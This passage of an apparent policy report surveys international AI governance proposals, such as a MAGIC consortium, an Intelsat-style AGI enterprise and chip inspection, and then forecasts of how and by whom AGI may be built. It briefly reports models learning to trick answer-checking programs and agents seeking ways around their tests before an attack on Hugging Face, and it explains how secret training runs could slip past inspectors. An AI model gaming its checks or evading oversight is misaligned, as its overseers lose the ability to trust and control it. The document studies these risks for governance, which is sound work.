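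CERN also publishes its results, whereas an AI centre could not safely publish everything, least of all the parameters of a powerful model. Chatham House notes that CERN has focused on fundamental science rather than technical standards. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favours a more ambitious version that would develop AI securely and in the global interest, though he is not sure it is the right overall plan. The EU has so far announced something smaller, a research programme called RAISE. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the blueprint, hopes RAISE could become the centre's research hub. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* dismisses the Commission's initiatives as far short of what Europe needs.

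### A single legal developer

Under the MAGIC proposal, governments would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above the limit. The governments would also track advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Inside MAGIC, researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded.

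The suggested limit of 10^24 operations is very low by current standards. It equals the rough estimate for a human lifetime of learning, which even a university department could afford. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much. Every frontier company would therefore have to stop its main work or move it into MAGIC.

Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, but only vetted scientists would see the research. They would work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for leaking it. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret while employing 130,000 people. It kept the secret from the public, but the Soviet government found out.

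They concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They set political feasibility aside. A larger gap is the lack of a voting rule, which leaves open who would decide that a model was safe enough to justify building the next one. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) pair MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute, so that the consortium could do its research without racing anyone.

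### A shared enterprise

The United States could have launched communications satellites alone in the early 1960s, but it sought partners to win over developing countries and keep the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States signed interim agreements with European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. The members put up the capital, and private contractors built the satellites.

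The AGI version would have nine founders. Five of them, the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the chip supply. Taiwan is even more important, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The enterprise would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but the enterprise might gain a big enough lead to pause at dangerous moments.

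Countries that did not join and did no frontier training would still receive shares, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI. In the race model, the shares lower enmity, because a country that profits when another country wins has less reason to cut corners to prevent it.

### Who could approve a training run

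The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

Under the draft treaty, major decisions, including the choice of contractor, the deployment of a model and the release of its parameters, need two-thirds of the votes. Starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, so it would need only a simple majority. The US, which would hold a majority of the votes, could approve or block any run alone. Its partners would have some influence beforehand, because the safety policy that the developers follow also needs two-thirds of the votes.

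Deployment seems to require allied support, since 52% is less than two-thirds. But shares owned by companies carry no votes, and the draft treaty treats influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the 10% for non-members presumably carries none either. The American share of the actual votes then depends on how much of the last 23% other countries buy:

| Equity bought by other countries | Equity with votes | US share of votes | Extra votes the US needs |
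|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 77.6% | none |
| 11% | 78% | 66.7% | none |
| 23% | 90% | 57.8% | 8.9% |

The US could thus deploy a model without any ally's consent until other countries had bought more than 11% of the equity. Forethought's main text prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders could then block deployment, however little they had invested. Allies' negotiators should note that the draft treaty omits this requirement.

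The original Intelsat was stricter. The US started with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts and launches. If those three countries voted with the US, a united Europe could therefore delay a launch but not stop it. If a training run counted as a launch, this rule would give allies more say over the run than the new design does.

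Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Every founding country's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted parameters, which nobody could unlock without the consent of six founders. If each founder could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop a run that it didn't have the votes to block. But half of the computers would be in the United States, where American soldiers could disconnect the switches. The encryption is harder to defeat by force, though Forethought isn't sure that it is technically feasible.

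Intelsat's first agreements were temporary, and the definitive agreements that replaced them in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. The US had accepted the prospect of a smaller vote because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. The AGI treaty would also be temporary, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then AGI might have made the American lead much larger, leaving the US with less reason to give up its majority.

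### Choosing not to build

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prevent AGI, at least until people know how to control it. He defines AGI as AI that acts autonomously, works across many fields and is highly intelligent. He would allow systems with only two of these properties, such as a highly intelligent program for designing drugs, and calls them "Tool AI". He expects them to provide most of the benefits people want from AGI.

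Aguirre's plan has four parts:

- Developers would measure and report all the compute they use for large models.
- Law and security features built into chips would cap the compute for training a model and for running it.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful.
- Rules would get stricter as systems became more dangerous, and the strongest would need guarantees of safety before anyone developed them.

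The cap on running models would limit long reasoning and large numbers of copies, which a cap on training alone would not do. A country could start on most of these measures by itself, but Aguirre would leave the longer-term limits to international agreements.

Other proposals begin with a treaty. The 2025 review *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends one that would require outside audits of training above a compute threshold and let a network of national safety institutes pause the training if the risks were unacceptable. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations outright and move every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so a small group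 could not reach it quickly on unmonitored computers.

### Checking chips and data centres

In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might detect forbidden training. Each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of how it had trained the model, and inspectors would check the fingerprints against those records. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

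Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a secret run used a fraction f of a country's chips, and they checked s chips at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^s

Suppose a country has a million registered H100s and somebody wants to finish a forbidden training run in 100 days. A run of 10^27 operations would take about 290,000 chips, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching it after checking only nine chips. It would also use hundreds of megawatts, so satellites and electricity companies would detect the site. A run of 10^24 operations would take about 290 chips and less power than a large office building. Inspectors would have to check about 10,000 chips to have the same chance of catching it.

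A high limit on compute is easy to verify but may come too late, since the largest known training run of mid-2025 had already used about 4 × 10^26 operations. Lowering it would give more protection but make verification much harder. Any limit would also have to fall over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues accept for MAGIC. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, work that needs 10^27 operations today will need about 4 × 10^25 in three years. If Byrnes is right that a few hundred graphics cards would be enough for strong AI, no practical limit on large clusters would work.

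Inspectors, like analysts of satellite images, would struggle to tell whether permitted chips were being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Evaluators working inside companies could tell, but a government that fears espionage would be reluctant to admit foreign evaluators.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

The US and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

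The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He says each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents.

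Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue should help to prevent misunderstandings, spread good practices for testing models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower written statement about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Even if the new promise were written down, it would limit how armies use AI but not what anyone builds.

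On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group's members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts check the safeguards, and AI serves the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

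Governments could sign the compact without stopping any project, since Burnham's four aims do not include a ban on superintelligence. A year earlier, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had gone much further, urging Britain to lead negotiations on a ban and to make pursuing superintelligence illegal at home.

Burnham discussed the risks with Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his speech. More than two months before the speech, Hassabis had called Amodei's September plan "the right path forward" and proposed an industry-wide standards body, according to NDTV's *"Governments Should Listen": Rishi Sunak Backs Calls To Slow Advanced AI Race* (2026). He was supporting common standards in general. In 2025, Hassabis thought international cooperation was necessary but "difficult" in the political climate, according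 to Hindustan Times' *Global cooperation on AI necessary but 'difficult' in today's geopolitical context*.

The prospects for an agreement have not obviously improved. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the US and China can manage, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. As of early December, the two countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and Britain has made a proposal, but no state has promised to forgo a training run.

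### Time, cheating and precedent

Even a treaty negotiated as quickly as Intelsat's might arrive after the AI systems it was meant to govern. The US created its negotiating company for Intelsat in August 1962 and signed the interim agreements two years later, and Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they would grow almost fiftyfold in two years. They would grow about sevenfold before the G20 summit in 2027, and Burnham himself thinks waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A simple pause among the few countries with frontier companies could come much sooner than a new organisation with its own data centres.

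Arms control has a mixed record on cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors who could find it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does have inspectors, has done better. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb, but only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade.

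Governments can monitor advanced chips much as they monitor enriched uranium, but a thief can copy a trained model in hours and run it on chips bought for ordinary business. The reward for cheating might also be larger than with nuclear weapons, because a state that secretly built the first superintelligence might expect to have no rivals afterwards, while a state with one secret bomb still faces rivals with hundreds.

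Hausenloy and colleagues prefer to cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It worked partly because industry could make substitutes. Aguirre's Tool AI is meant to be the substitute for AGI. If narrow tools can do most of what businesses would buy AGI for, businesses would lose little under a ban, but otherwise every member of the treaty would have a growing reason to leave.

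Forethought worked out its plan in detail partly in case some event suddenly changed political opinion. A worse accident than the attack on Hugging Face might do that, but either the US or China could still make a global agreement fail by refusing to join. The Netherlands would also have unusual influence because of ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought suggests that countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold such equipment unless the US shared control. The Dutch government might then have to choose between banning exports, which could bring the US into a joint project, and trading as usual, which would help American companies build strong AI without one.

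## What surveys and forecasts say about the routes

Most surveys of AI researchers cover when strong AI will arrive. A few also cover how it will arrive, and forecasting websites collect predictions about who will build it. The answers matter to governments considering a treaty, because a limit on large computing clusters would be much more effective if strong AI comes from scaling than if it comes from a new method that needs little computing power.

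### The approaches experts named in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from late 2012 and the first half of 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to choose, from a list of 17 options, one or more "research approaches that might contribute the most" to HLMI.

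They invited about 550 people and got 170 replies. These came from 43 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 participants in two AGI conferences, 26 members of the Greek AI association, and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Ten of the options did as follows:

| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science, the study of how people think | 47.9% |
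| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| None, because no method will ever work | 17.8% |

The percentages for the 17 options add up to about 473%, so the average respondent chose nearly five. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets turned out to be the main ingredients of the scaling route, but each was chosen by fewer than 40% of respondents. Cognitive science, the most popular choice, has contributed much less to frontier models. A third of respondents expected help from an unknown method, and the transformer, which came a few years later, supports their view.

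The four groups gave similar answers except about whole brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI conference participants chose and none of the most-cited authors did. Only 29 of those hundred authors replied. If eight of the hundred had favored emulation, a random sample of 29 would have missed all eight about 6% of the time. Support among these authors was therefore low, but not necessarily zero.

The audience at the two AGI conferences had probably heard more about brain emulation than most AI researchers, which may help explain the 46%. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other, and Bostrom had co-written the roadmap for brain emulation. No one has yet faithfully emulated even a worm, so the most-cited authors' scepticism looks more accurate so far.

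Some respondents seem to have answered carelessly. About 30 of them chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only two answered "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing. Müller and Bostrom had included the list partly to make people think before they answered the question about dates, and did not attach much importance to the specific options. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

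They also reprint results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years of AI research. About 49% of respondents expected people to understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought within 50 years. Only about 19% expected machines to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence in that time. Many participants evidently expected the understanding of the brain to come first. Twenty years later, models can do a lot of intellectual work, although nobody understands the brain nearly that well.

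### Whether current methods will be enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed people for a report on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

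The AAAI (2025) survey received 475 responses. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly at universities, 19% did corporate research, and about a fifth were students. People could skip topics, and just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar share answered the AGI question, the 76% represents about 200 people.

Of the respondents, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, as in older AI programs. Astra, a neural network, has since solved the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing down rules and, where the testers allowed it, running its own programs. A respondent could count that as a symbolic technique or as evidence that developers don't need to build such techniques in.

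"Scaling up current approaches" is just as ambiguous. In early 2025, reasoning models were only a few months old, and some respondents may have been thinking only of larger pretraining runs. Others may have included reinforcement learning and everything else that developers already did. The 76% could still be right under either reading, because the survey set no deadline and nobody has built a system that is generally agreed to be AGI. But progress since then has weakened some of the reasons to agree with them.

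People who doubt that scaling is enough may still expect scaled-up models to be part of the first strong AI. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures in which strong AI arrives, and sorts them by what it took:

| What it took | Number of futures |
|---|---|
| Scaling alone | 20 |
| Scaling and automated research | 30 |
| Scaling, automated research and a new method | 20 |
| A new method alone | 15 |
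| A new method and automated research | 10 |
| Brain emulation | 5 |

Scaling plays a part in 70 of these futures, automated research in 60, a new method in 45 and brain emulation in 5. As probabilities, these add up to 180%. The forecaster has made no mistake, because a future that needs two routes counts towards both. To find the chance that scaling or automated research plays a part, she has to subtract the 50 futures that contain both:

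70% + 60% − 50% = 80%

She would probably have sided with AAAI's majority, since scaling alone is enough in only 20 futures. If she counted AI that automates research as one of the "current approaches", the number would rise to 50 and she might have called the odds even. If she had to assign every future to one main route in a survey, scaling's share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how she classified the mixed cases. Two people with the same expectations could therefore seem to disagree completely.

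Sarma and colleagues divide expert opinion into three types, but these do not correspond to separate routes. "Scaling maximalists" expect a combination of two routes, larger models and AI-assisted research, to produce AGI by the early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning also needs new ideas. "Economic skeptics" expect AI to change the economy slowly, however capable it becomes. Their view concerns what happens after strong AI exists, so they can also belong to either of the other types. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that experts often hold mixed views.

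### Predictions about the builder

Questions on forecasting websites are about events that people can later check. By October 2025, 355 people had answered Metaculus' question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024), and their combined forecast was 5%. Metaculus resolved the question as "No" at the end of the year.

Metaculus also asks who will develop the first AGI. Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a similar market called *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* The table compares the two.

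| Builder | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, April 2025 | Manifold, Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google / Alphabet | 35.2% | 33.1% | 20% | 24% |
| OpenAI (with Microsoft on Manifold) | 21.5% | 21.6% | 31% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 17.7% | 26.4% | 16% | 12% |
| A government or several | – | – | 9% | 9% |
| A university, nonprofit or independent researcher | – | – | 0.9% | 0.7% |

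Anthropic gained nearly nine points on Metaculus in seven months, mostly from companies outside the top three. But only 78 people had made a forecast by June, and all these figures predate Astra. Metaculus and Manifold had different favourites. Manifold's own markets also differed, since Google DeepMind was the favourite in two of the others, according to The Information.

The forecasters agree much more about what kind of organization will build the first AGI. In July 2026, Metaculus showed an 87% chance that it would come from a for-profit corporation. On MaxR's question about universities, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, Metaculus users had put the chance at 4% by October 2024. These numbers are reasonable because private companies have most of the chips and staff. They are less useful for judging the chance of a merger under state direction,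 because the same project could count as a company's work or a government's.

The rules of the Manifold market also change what its percentages mean. The market pays out on the first builder to *reveal* AGI publicly, so a company or an army that kept its AGI secret would not win. If nobody has achieved AGI by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress, so someone who thinks AGI is impossible could still bet on Google.

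Forecasts about countries are harder to interpret. In April 2025, the Manifold market *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* gave a Chinese company a 3% chance of leading. Its creator would decide the winner by his own judgement of the models he could use. Leading at the end of 2025 also doesn't mean building AGI first, since a country a few months behind then might catch up by 2030.

A question about the method would be even harder to settle. If the first strong AI were a language model that kept learning by writing and testing its own programs, a judge would have to decide whether it was based on current methods. Researchers already disagree about this for existing systems.

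### Dates that imply a route

A predicted date can also indicate a route if only some routes could be finished by then. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company automates its own AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, later moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Either date leaves too little time to emulate a human brain, unless AI does most of the work. If automated research sped up progress only slightly, his forecast would lose its main support.

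The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, got a much later answer in April and May 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. The chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (half of 80%), though one can't strictly multiply medians from two questions. Comparing only the two dates thus understates how much this forecast differs from Kokotajlo's.

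A median of 2050 is hard to reconcile with a strong research loop that starts in the next few years. It fits slow scaling, a new method found in the 2040s, or a long political delay. A late date is therefore much weaker evidence about the route than an early one.

Different definitions probably explain little of this gap. The institute requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. One target in AI Futures' model, an AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is at least as demanding. The two groups seem to disagree about how fast progress will be, and especially about how much AI will speed it up.

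Other forecasts depend more on definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, while for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time needed for economic deployment. But respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so much of the 69-year difference probably arises because the HLMI question asked about tasks and the other asked about whole occupations. In early 2026, Metaculus users expected AGI in about 2033, using criteria less demanding than many other definitions.

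Sarma and colleagues use the term HLMI inconsistently. Their summary defines it as machines that outperform people at every task, while a later chapter defines it as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. The first standard is far harder to meet, so a reader who compared the 2047 date with Müller and Bostrom's results might mistake a change of definition for a change of opinion. The inconsistency may be partly due to language models having written most of the report's first drafts.

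### Scenarios without probabilities

A scenario describes how events might fit together, and it can be useful even if its author thinks it unlikely. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios, each with two possible endings, by two questions. The first is whether AI-automated research leads quickly to general-purpose agents or progress levels off. The second is whether a single developer dominates or several compete. These questions cover how strong AI is built and who builds it, so the scenarios describe whole routes better than most surveys do.

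In the scenario "Plateau", developers run short of good text by 2026. They turn to reinforcement learning, but each field needs its own program to check answers, and the models learn to trick these programs. American investment stalls, and by late 2026 progress has nearly stopped. In 2027 the leading company tries one last training run, with five times more compute than any public model. In one ending the run brings only modest gains, and in the other it works and competitors soon copy it.

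Part of this scenario looks accurate. Developers rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, and the attack on Hugging Face began with agents looking for a way around their tests. But investment has grown enormously and models have kept improving, so the timing was wrong. The scenario may still have identified a real obstacle, since the data shortage could arrive later.

*AI 2027* follows one path in great detail, which makes it easy to imagine and to check. But every added detail makes the whole story less probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%. Readers may well come away thinking the path is more likely than it is.

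### How far to trust the forecasters

No AGI forecast has been settled yet, so nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about when AI would arrive. It found that experts' predictions closely resembled both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the forecast, though the evidence for this pattern is limited.

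There is some evidence that forecasters are skilled at short-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so people who expect it early can be good at predicting the next year's test scores. This accuracy doesn't show that they are right about what will happen once AI does most of the research, since no earlier year resembles that situation.

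Questions about the builder are seldom settled either, but Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* was. The final forecast gave OpenAI 29% and "another organization", meaning none of the six named companies, 28%. The correct answer was "another organization". A single result can't show whether the forecasters were any good, because something with a 28% chance should happen fairly often.

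The outcome of a forecasting question can depend on its wording. Around the end of 2025, the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during the following year, according to The Information. Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Whether that counts as an announcement depends on the rules of the bet, and the answer would show very little about what Astra can do.

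The choice of respondents may matter even more for routes than for dates. People who go to AGI conferences have already decided that AGI is a sensible goal, and researchers tend to work on methods they believe in. Epoch AI describes its respondents, roughly, as junior AI professionals who worry about terrible outcomes. AAAI's respondents were mostly academics, few of whom can train a frontier model. Staff at frontier companies know more about the latest methods, but they profit when investors believe in those methods.

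Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many forecasters read the same results, know one another and respond to the same product launches. If they have all misjudged how well test scores carry over to real work, they will err in the same direction.

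Forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of transistors on a chip became a target, and the industry planned its investments around it. Similarly, investors who expect scaling to produce strong AI pay for larger data centres, which makes scaling more likely to produce it first. How much they spend shows how seriously they take this route, but it is poor evidence that the other routes would have failed with the same funding.
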